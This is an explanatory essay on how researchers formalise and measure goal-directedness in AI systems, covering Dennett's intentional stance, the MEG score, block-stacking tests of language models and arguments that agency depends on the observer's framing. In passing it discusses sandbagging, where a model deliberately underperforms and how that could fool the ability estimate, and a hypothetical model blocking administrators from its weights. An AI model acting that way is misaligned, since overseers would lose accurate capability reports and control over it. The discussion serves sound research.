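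The researchers leave open whether people would agree with the verdicts, but suggest comparing them with human judgements. This would be worth doing, since the only check so far is that the results look sensible on a handful of paths.

### How well the method captures Dennett's idea

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the method and considered it a great first step but not a satisfactory formal version of the intentional stance.

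One of Shimi's complaints is that Orseau and colleagues present devices as the counterpart of the physical stance, although "turn when there is a wall in front" contains no physics and is much more like a description from the design stance, which they set aside. Shimi thinks this is a minor point, and the calculation is the same whatever the two sides are called. But the choice of devices limits what a verdict of "agent" can show. In the maze, the goal only had to predict the path better than rules that look one cell ahead and remember one move. A rule with a longer memory might have predicted the same path better.

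A more serious complaint is that the method equates having a goal with acting optimally, apart from random slips. But someone taking the intentional stance often predicts that a system will act suboptimally, because its beliefs may be incomplete or false. Shimi's example is an average chess player, who is obviously trying to win but has no chance against a grandmaster. Such a player's mistakes aren't random, but an ε-greedy model with one best move in a position assigns the same probability to giving away the queen as to playing the second-best move.

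Orseau and colleagues can answer part of this. In their general formulation, the agent's model of its environment may be wrong and may improve with experience, so an observer could predict that the triangle will go where it mistakenly expects a balloon. In their experiments, they instead worked out the best moves from the maze's actual layout. But false beliefs don't explain the mistakes of the chess player, who may know the rules and see the whole board but be unable to think far enough ahead. To predict those mistakes, the observer needs a model of the player's limits. Dennett's observer has such a model after learning that a program misses traps more than four moves deep.

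McGregor and colleagues offer one way to do this. They ask whether a system does as well as possible within a restricted class, such as all systems with a certain amount of memory. MacDermott and colleagues later proposed a score that allows for every level of competence.

Shimi's remaining objections are about which goals to allow. If any utility function can count as a goal, one of them will reward exactly the squares that the triangle visited. Simon McGregor and colleagues proved that for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal thing to do. The triangle running in circles could believe, for example, that leaving its path even once would destroy its chances of success for ever. McGregor also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, and the later work presents the theorem as a challenge that any attempt to detect agents from their behaviour has to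 overcome.

The theorem is a bigger problem for the approach in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), where Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo propose checking whether a system's dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals, instead of comparing how well the stances predict. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation.) If consistency with some goal and some set of beliefs were all that mattered, and the observer looked only at behaviour, every deterministic system would pass. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework does not yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better than others.

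A Bayesian observer can discount a contrived goal by giving it a very low prior. Suppose each additional bit in a goal's description halves its prior weight. A goal that simply lists the circling triangle's 25 moves takes 50 bits, or 34.7 nats, so it saves no more than Dennett's bit map does. That is the same as the score for blind guessing and far worse than the device mixture's 18.01 nats.

Orseau and colleagues saw that this might not be enough. An agent description isn't penalised for planning, since the observer works out the best actions and that work adds nothing to the description's length. If devices are penalised for computing time, almost anything could come out as an agent. For that case they suggest counting the length of every goal twice. Shimi couldn't find an example that defeats this remedy, but called it ad hoc, because there is no particular reason to count the length twice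 rather than three times. It also penalises ordinary goals. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe would lose a further 13.9 nats, about twice the evidence that the triangle provided by going straight to the magenta balloon.

Shimi's worry about trivial goals is easier to answer. Shimi argued that a goal that values every outcome equally makes every action optimal, and so would fit any behaviour as well as possible. But when all four directions tie for best, the agent in this method chooses among them at random, so the goal gives each a probability of at most 0.25 and predicts no better than chance. Shimi also mentions almost trivial goals, which give the same reward everywhere except in one state. The balloon goals have this form, but they still make definite predictions, because later utility counts for less and the quickest routes are therefore best.

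None of this came up in the experiments, because the researchers chose the four goals by hand. Shimi saw this as a real problem for anyone who doesn't already know what goals a system might have. Xu and Rivera draw goals at random instead of choosing them. Their score is the probability of getting a policy by picking random rewards and then acting almost optimally for them, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. They generated ten thousand small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy kept the system in the same state, which the near-optimal policies tended not to do. A high score means that a policy would suit many possible goals, so the observer can't learn from it which goal, if any, the system has.

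Xu and Rivera also point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. To apply it, the observer has to know the best action in every situation for every candidate goal. A computer can work this out easily when there are four balloons, but for a chatbot the situations would include every conversation it might have.

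## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate depends partly on how long the observer watches. MacDermott and colleagues designed a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), that avoids this problem. MEG measures how much better than chance an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal with some level of competence. Watching the system repeat its task makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise it.

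### How the score works

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on before it goes left or right. The observer represents the goal of getting the cheese as a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. This mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

An observer who assumed the mouse was perfect at seeking cheese would give any wrong turn a probability of zero, so a single wrong turn would refute the assumption. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success a system could have at the goal, from always getting the cheese to never getting it. For each level, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They measure randomness by *entropy*, which is high when a policy's choices are hard to predict.

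Randomness matters because many policies have the same success rate. A mouse could get the cheese 80 per cent of the time by succeeding 80 per cent of the time on each side, or by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The second policy has less entropy, 0.34 nats against 0.50, because it includes a preference for the left. An observer who knows only that the mouse wants cheese has no reason to expect that preference, so the model leaves it out.

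The observer now has one model for each level of success, and picks the one that best predicts what the system actually does. The last step is to subtract the score of someone who guesses uniformly among the options:

MEG_U(π) = max over m in M_U of E_π [ Σ_t ( ln m(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n_t) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, U is the utility function, and the set M_U contains the most random policy for each level of success. At decision t, the system is in situation s_t and chooses action a_t from n_t options. E_π is the average over everything that can happen when the system follows π.

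For the mouse, the best model also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A uniform guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. For a mouse that never goes the wrong way, the best model predicts every move with certainty and scores 0, so its MEG is 0.69 nats.

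The same arithmetic gives the scores for other mice, and for mice that face ten such choices independently of each other.

| Moves towards the cheese | MEG, one choice | MEG, ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 1.93 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 3.68 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 6.93 |

Raw scores grow with the number of decisions. With ten choices, the 80 per cent mouse scores 1.9 nats, nearly three times as much as a perfect mouse with one choice, though it pursues the cheese no more reliably than before. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and a longer task allows more evidence. Comparing the raw scores of a system that makes three decisions and one that makes three thousand is therefore misleading. Dividing each score by the highest possible one would help, since the 80 per cent mouse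 would then get 28 per cent however many choices it has, but the result would no longer be an amount of evidence.

A mouse that always goes left scores zero, because it gets the cheese half the time and the most random way to do that is to toss a coin. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would get the full 0.69. As with the robot and its charger, the observer has to see the target in different places to tell whether the behaviour is aimed at it or is just a habit.

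Guessing is also a much weaker baseline than the mechanical rules that Orseau and colleagues used. A thermostat that heats exactly when the room is too cold would get the maximum score for keeping the room near the right temperature, although a description of its mechanism predicts its behaviour just as well. So a high MEG shows that assuming the goal predicts behaviour better than guessing does, but a description without a goal might predict it equally well.

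### Longer tasks and costly mistakes

In longer tasks, an early move can matter because of the moves it makes possible later. MacDermott and colleagues handle this with *soft-optimal* policies, which choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best:

m(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions. β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, the policy is completely random, and as β grows, the policy approaches perfect play. For the 80 per cent mouse, β is ln 2, or about 0.69.

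The observer finds the values by working backwards from the last decision, where an action's value is its expected utility. The value of an earlier action also includes a softened average of the next actions' values, weighted towards the best of them. The observer then tries a value of β and compares the model with the real system, raising β if the system does better at the goal than the model and lowering it if the system does worse, until the two do equally well. MacDermott and colleagues proved that there is exactly one most random policy for each level of success in a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

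The soft-optimal model partly addresses Shimi's complaint that an ε-greedy model treats all mistakes alike. Suppose a chess player has three moves, worth 1, 0.8 and −1, the last of which gives away the queen. If β is 2, the model gives them probabilities of about 59, 40 and 1 per cent, so the player should choose the second-best move fairly often and hardly ever lose the queen. But the values still come from a correct calculation of where each move leads, so the model can't predict a specific weakness, such as a program's tendency to fall into traps more than four moves deep.

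### Rescaling, influence and avoidance

Utility numbers are partly a matter of convention. Writing +2 for getting the cheese and −2 for missing it, instead of +1 and −1, describes the same goal. MEG stays the same too, because the same policies are the most random ones at each level of success. But researchers who infer goals from behaviour often put the utility function straight into the soft-optimal formula with β fixed at 1. MacDermott and colleagues show that this would make the same mouse look more goal-directed when the numbers double. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the prediction score would improve from −0.13 to −0.018.

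MEG is never negative, because uniform guessing is always one of the available models. The maximum score for a decision with n options is ln n nats, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four. A system is sure to reach this maximum only if it follows the one policy that is best for the goal. If two of four directions are equally good, the model assigns each a probability of one half, so a system that always chooses one of them scores only 0.69 nats for that move. Success at an easy goal counts for less because it could more easily be accidental.

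When a system's decisions have no effect on the goal, MEG is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing, so the goal adds nothing to the prediction. Dennett's lectern therefore scores zero, because it has no choice about where it stands. A chatbot would also score zero for the goal of having it rain tomorrow, if nothing it writes affects the weather.

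A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. This is because multiplying a utility function by −1 leaves the set of most random policies unchanged, and consistent avoidance is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistent pursuit. To tell the two apart, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse at the goal than random choice would, which would give the cheese-avoiding mouse −0.69. An observer who uses the unsigned score and reports only that an AI is "highly goal-directed with respect to user safety" leaves out whether the AI promotes user safety or undermines it.

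### Intermediate goals

Systems often pursue one outcome in order to get another. MacDermott and colleagues proved that when a system influences a later outcome only through an earlier one, its MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high as for the later one. This assumes the observer allows every possible utility function over each outcome. They call the earlier outcome a *pseudo-terminal goal* because the system behaves as though it wanted that outcome for its own sake.

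Suppose a delivery robot charges overnight, and its choices during the night affect the next day's deliveries only through the battery level in the morning. If an observer can predict those choices by assuming that the robot wants to make deliveries, then the observer can predict them at least as well by assuming some goal about the battery. The observer can construct this goal by giving each battery level the average utility of the deliveries that would follow from it. Any policy then has the same expected utility under both goals, so any model of the robot's choices based on the delivery goal can also be based on the battery goal.

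The theorem doesn't apply if the robot also chooses where to park and some parking spaces are closer to its customers, because the battery is then no longer the only way its choices affect the deliveries. An agent may also want an intermediate state to vary with circumstances. A robot that needs a door open on some days and shut on others wouldn't look very goal-directed towards an open door, even though it cares about the door every day.

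Observers therefore don't always have to wait for the distant future. MacDermott and colleagues remark that an agent directed towards next week must also be directed towards tomorrow. The reverse doesn't follow, since the robot might score highly on battery level without having deliveries as a goal. For the same reason, MEG can't show whether a system pursues something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

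### When the observer doesn't know the goal

An observer might suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. The observer then specifies a class of possible utility functions, calculates MEG for each, and takes the highest. The observer can also name only the variables that the goal might concern and allow any utility function over them. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, and because the scale of a utility function makes no difference, there are just three to try: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it and one that is indifferent.

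With more variables, there are too many utility functions to list. MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights together with β, searching for the combination that best predicts the system's behaviour. The search can stop at a fairly good goal and miss the best one, so the score it finds is a lower bound on the true score.

If any goal is allowed, contrived goals become a problem again. A Bayesian observer can give them low priors, but MEG uses whichever goal in the class best predicts behaviour, however complicated it is. MacDermott and colleagues rely on the observer to leave the system's own actions out of the variables, so that a goal has to concern the results of those actions. The score therefore depends heavily on which variables the observer picks.

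### Cliffs and wind

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, the wind has a 30 per cent chance of carrying the system one square further up than its move would have taken it. The system gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

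The first experiment varied the error rate, which is how often the system acted at random. Noisier policies scored lower, as they should. The known-goal score, which uses the actual rewards of CliffWorld, fell from 2.4 nats at an error rate of 0.1 to 0.95 at 0.3 and 0.20 at 0.5. The unknown-goal score, which uses the best utility function over squares that the search could find, fell from 26.1 nats to 11.0 and 2.9 at the same error rates. By 0.9, both scores were close to zero.

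The known-goal scores are surprisingly low, though. An optimal policy for the single goal square scored 37.8, so a 10 per cent error rate removed nearly all of that score. This is probably because these systems slip just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a soft-optimal model predicts fewer slips there if the goal penalises falling. To allow for the falls, the observer has to lower β, which makes the model's predictions about every other move less definite too. When the goal is unknown, the search can find one that penalises falls less, which would explain why the unknown-goal score drops much less. MEG therefore has the opposite weakness to the ε-greedy model, because it does badly on systems whose mistakes are equally likely however serious the consequences.

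Another experiment made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score falls by about half overall, with a small rise at four squares. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easier, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system is aiming for that goal. The unknown-goal score hardly changes. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the real goal does.

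An observer who relied on the unknown-goal score would therefore conclude that the system had a narrower goal than the one its designers rewarded. Its behaviour on this grid is consistent with that conclusion. Finding out what the system would do without the nearest squares would require changing the grid, for example by walling them off.

The one-square row also shows the problem with the search. The real goal was a utility function over squares, of the kind the network was meant to represent, and it scored 37.8. A perfect search should have scored at least that high, but the average over several runs was 34.3.

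These experiments ran on a laptop, but the calculations may become impractical in larger worlds. The observer must also be able to test different policies in the system's environment, because a recording of the system's behaviour doesn't show what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### A mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG's definition is too permissive as it stands, because any agent would be goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. In one of their cases, the mouse lives in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, and they argue that an observer can't distinguish random wandering from pursuit of cheese.

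The calculation gives the opposite result, a score of zero. All policies get the same amount of cheese, namely none, so the only model in the set is uniform guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this result but point out that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid. They say the score therefore doesn't show that the mouse isn't goal-directed, only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

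That is true, but it isn't much of a problem for a measure of how much a goal helps predict behaviour. MEG isn't a ranking within one environment. A score of zero nats means that assuming the mouse wants cheese doesn't help the observer predict what it does, which is what we would expect when there is no cheese. They are right that zero doesn't prove the mouse has no taste for cheese, since it might run straight to a piece if someone put one down. MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

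Suppose the mouse wrongly believes there is cheese and searches the grid corner by corner. Anyone watching would say it was looking for something, and could use that to predict its next move. MEG for getting cheese is still zero, because the calculation uses the actual consequences of the mouse's moves rather than the ones it expects. Dennett's observer could still treat the mouse as seeking cheese, since the intentional stance includes attributing false beliefs.

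Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They accept that MEG may already deal with this case. It does, because if the stone has only one option, anyone can predict its behaviour perfectly without assuming that it wants cheese.

In their last case of this kind, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the result on lack of influence might apply here, but say this depends on how one formalises the situation and what it means to affect a utility function. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, its choice of direction makes no difference, so all policies are equally good and the score is zero. If the utility also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, and one route is shorter, its choice matters and the score can be positive. They are right that the answer depends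 on the formalisation, but these are two different goals, and it seems reasonable for them to get different scores. Their wider argument that goal-directedness has no objective measure doesn't depend on these cases.

### Separating willingness from ability

A limitation that matters more in practice is that MEG does not distinguish ability from effort. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that tries its best and a mouse with an excellent sense of smell that gets distracted might both go the right way 80 per cent of the time. Both would score 0.19 nats, so judging how hard a system is trying also requires knowing what it could have done.

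Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, later took up this question for language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that performance on a task says more about capability than about goal-directedness. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is

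GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means that the researchers have underestimated what it can do. For the mouse with the poor sense of smell, 80 per cent is the most it could achieve, so it gets (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The distracted mouse could have got the cheese every time, so its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

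Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could in theory deal with their black hole case, but the formula as it stands can't. The mouse does exactly as well by moving randomly as by using all its abilities, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. MEG gives a score of zero, which is more useful in this case.

#### Stacking blocks

Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by giving it tasks that they could break into parts. They placed language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The models acted by writing commands such as "measure" or "stack", and could reason in text before each one.

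In the simplest task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It isn't given their heights, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. One measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, but the average of four is off by about 0.4, and the average of sixteen by about 0.2. There is no limit on measurements, so a model whose goal is the tallest tower should measure each block many times.

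The researchers separately asked each model only to measure the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. The simulations showed how tall a model's towers should be if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was the only task. If random pairs averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 18 and the model's towers 17, the model would score (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

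Another task tests how hard a model thinks. The model is given the blocks' heights at the start and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. The researchers tested separately how many arrangements the model could think of, how accurately it could calculate their heights, and how well it could pick the best one. In a third task, the model also has to build the towers, while 20 per cent of its actions are replaced with random ones and passages from Wikipedia appear at random as distractions. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

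#### Most models held something back

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task thirty times for each number of blocks. All eight are now well behind the best models. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when the task involved gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and on the two tasks that involved measuring, their shortfall was too small for the researchers to be sure it was real.

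Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then continued without them and built a poor pair of towers. Yet in a run of the tower-building task, the same model took ten readings, including four for each of the two blocks that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower, so it evidently could measure carefully.

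The results also separate goal-directedness from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a given pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. No model did the combined planning and building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly for goal-directedness on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

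One alternative explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To test this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the parts of the task one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length can't be the full explanation, although it did hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance in some conditions.

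The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers collapsed a tower of blocks to see whether the model would rebuild it. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and not just of the task. They say that an ideal evaluation would use hundreds of tasks across tens of domains, whereas all these tests took place in the same world of blocks.

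The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa, in a short review headed *GDM paper*, interprets the same results more favourably to the models. He puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and even GPT-4 above 70 per cent, and concludes that the test is mostly saturated. It therefore can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that no model reached the maximum on everything, which is compatible with Kwa's point but matters less for tracking newer models.

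#### Telling models to try harder

If willingness differs from ability, it should be possible to change a model's results without teaching it anything. Everitt and colleagues either encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" or discouraged it by saying its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". On the tower-building task, encouragement improved its results and discouragement worsened them, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did far worse than it could have by using its abilities fully.

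Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, ran a broader test with five models and ten prompts. Telling a model that its task was meaningless, or that effort would make no difference, reliably led to shorter answers, which a language model acting as judge rated lower for effort and quality. A promise of $1,000 made models report more motivation and choose the task more often, but motivating prompts didn't consistently improve the work. Discouragement thus seems to have more effect than encouragement, as one would expect if the models were already using most of their abilities.

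A simpler explanation for the effect of discouragement is that the model may treat "there is no point in trying hard" as an instruction and comply by giving a short, careless answer. In that case the prompt has changed the goal, and the model may be pursuing the new one perfectly well.

Nahum and colleagues also asked models to rate their motivation from 0 to 100 before each task. The ratings were fairly stable and correlated at 0.33 with overall performance. It is hard to tell how much of the correlation reflects willingness, because the tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion. A model might report little motivation for counting to a billion because it can't do it.

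#### What the estimate of ability assumes

Everitt and colleagues can only detect slacking that happens in the large task and not in the small ones. A model that took one careless measurement in both would appear to be bad at measuring but to be making full use of the skill it has. They acknowledge that they are assuming small tasks need less goal-directedness. The assumption is plausible for a model with no reason to hide anything. It is riskier for one use Kwa suggests, detecting *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that sandbagged consistently on both the small tasks and the large one would appear less capable than it is, but fully goal-directed.

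The method also needs tasks that divide into parts from which researchers can calculate the overall result. Stacking blocks meets this condition, but much of what people ask of AI agents doesn't. Arghal and colleagues' probes offer another way to allow for one kind of ability. On grids with few walls, 88 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probes recovered. On the most maze-like grids, only 37 per cent would have been, and the remaining mistakes could have come from poor planning, weak pursuit of the goal or errors in reading the map.

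A low score may also reflect a conflict between goals. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and note that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops after one measurement may be neglecting the tower because it is pursuing brevity, much as people trade off a task against saving energy. To find out, an observer would have to treat brevity as a candidate goal too and check how well it predicts the model's behaviour.

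## The argument that goal-directedness has no objective measure

To calculate any of these scores, an observer first has to choose something, such as a list of candidate goals, the variables that a goal may concern, or some small tasks that reveal what a system can do. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure can avoid such choices. Their subject is agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. The argument runs as follows:

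1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
2. Nobody can judge whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.
3. So a system has or lacks agency only relative to a set of such choices, which they call a *reference frame*.

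If the argument works, it applies to goal-directedness as well, since having a goal is one of the four conditions.

### Four choices about a thermostat

An observer judging whether a thermostat is an agent has to decide where the thermostat ends. It could be just the box on the wall, which takes in a temperature and sends out an on or off signal. It could include the heater, in which case its output is heat. It could also include the person who turns the dial, in which case the system sets its own target. Abel and colleagues give a software example, a learning program that uses a neural network to process its observations. An observer can draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the program's best policy can change with the boundary.

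A system must also act, rather than only be moved by its surroundings. A bird flapping its wings acts, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. A thermostat is harder to classify. It switches the heater on, but only because the air cooled and an engineer wired it to respond. Whether it counts as the source of the switching depends on which of these causes the observer includes in the model.

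A working thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room at the temperature on the dial. If it breaks and always sets the room to 20 degrees, an observer could say that its goal is now 20 degrees, and this would fit everything it does. Abel and colleagues add that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a principle, such as preferring simple goals or accepting only those that help with prediction.

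MEG would not rule out the broken thermostat's goal. If the thermostat could have set other temperatures, assuming that it aims for 20 degrees predicts its behaviour perfectly, so MEG gives that goal the maximum score, even though "it always sets 20 degrees" predicts the behaviour just as well. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

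A thermostat adapts to its inputs in the sense that it heats a cold room and not a warm one, but it follows the same rule all winter, so in another sense it doesn't adapt. Abel and colleagues say that the observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptive.

These choices don't all support the conclusion equally well. Choosing a boundary means choosing which thing to ask about, and two people who ask about different things can both be right. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary may seem a special case, and say their argument doesn't rest on it alone. But much the same is true of adaptivity. Once two people have explained that one means "responds to the temperature" and the other means "changes its rule", they no longer disagree. The choice of goal supports the conclusion better, because two people can agree about which box they are watching, what it does and what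 their words mean, and still attribute different goals to it.

### Systems that draw their own boundaries

Abel and colleagues took their conditions largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who set a stricter first condition in *Defining Agency* (2009). They require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, as they think even very simple cells do. Having a boundary isn't enough, because an observer can draw one around anything. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, they argue, that observer would need another observer to do the same, and so on forever.

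The regress is less of a threat to measures based on prediction. MacDermott and colleagues ran their calculations on a laptop. The accuracy of the laptop's predictions doesn't depend on where anyone draws its boundary, and nobody has to establish that the laptop is an agent before judging that accuracy.

The stricter condition offers a way to resist the second step of the argument, at least for living things. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues similarly about goals, contrasting the target that a designer assigns to a machine with an organism's tendency to preserve the conditions for its own survival, which comes from how the organism is organised. The science writer Philip Ball, in *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, also defends agency as a genuine property of organisms. He compares it to phase transitions such as freezing, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules.

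A chess program does nothing to keep itself in existence. If having goals requires doing so, the program would have no goals of its own, however reliably it wins. But this would change the question about AI rather than answer it, because someone who wants to predict what the program will do next would still need a way to describe its tendency to win.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

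Abel and colleagues base their point about the source of action on a 2022 paper by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt and MacDermott. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its actions differently if they had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

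Their main example is a mouse on ice. It can step left or right, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it steps left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the left 90 per cent of the time, and let the mouse learn this over many trials. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start stepping left. The same thing should happen if they leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that keeps stepping right in both cases merely had a habit.

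By this test, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooling device, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the resulting policy generally doesn't, because nobody updates it after training. Some language models may be an exception, since a model that changes its plan when a user says a tool now works differently seems to pass the test without retraining.

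Kenton and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that takes a set of variables and the results of experiments on them, and labels some variables as decisions and others as the goals of those decisions. These labels depend on which variables the modeller included. Their example of this uses three variables, which are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and the correctness of its readings.

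| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a decision in one model, a goal in another and neither in the model with all three variables. Kenton and colleagues don't regard these results as contradictory. Someone designed a blueprint to produce a particular thermometer, which they wanted for its correct readings, so each model describes part of the same process.

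All three models contain a decision-maker, but MacDermott and colleagues found a case where a change of variables makes the agent disappear. The procedure relies on *mechanism variables*, which represent how other variables behave, such as the probability that the mouse slips. One can draw essentially the same model of a mouse and its cheese with or without these variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott and colleagues avoided this problem by defining MEG for ordinary causal models, which don't need mechanism variables. So a better definition can sometimes remove one of the modeller's choices, even if others remain.

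Some modelling choices are also mistaken. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning systems in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward they will bring. They accept two models of this design as accurate, a detailed one with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent. But they reject a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, because it would imply that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, when in practice it is. They also advise modellers to include only variables that someone could measure and change, and to choose variables so that no value of one logically rules out a value of another. All three thermometer models meet these conditions, but many other models don't.

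### A fit between a model and a system

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion starting from the measures themselves. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness reveals a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it, not an underlying property of the system. They say anyone who follows Dennett has to accept this, since he allowed that one system can have several equally good interpretations.

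Part of their case is that goals can be more or less detailed. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want the cheese now or be content to claim it and eat it later. More generally, they ask how an observer could distinguish a goal with several conditions from one with the same conditions plus another. They compare this to a language model that blocks administrators from accessing its weights. Even if an observer predicts this behaviour perfectly, the model might be trying to keep everyone out, protect its weights from change, or just finish its current task without interruption.

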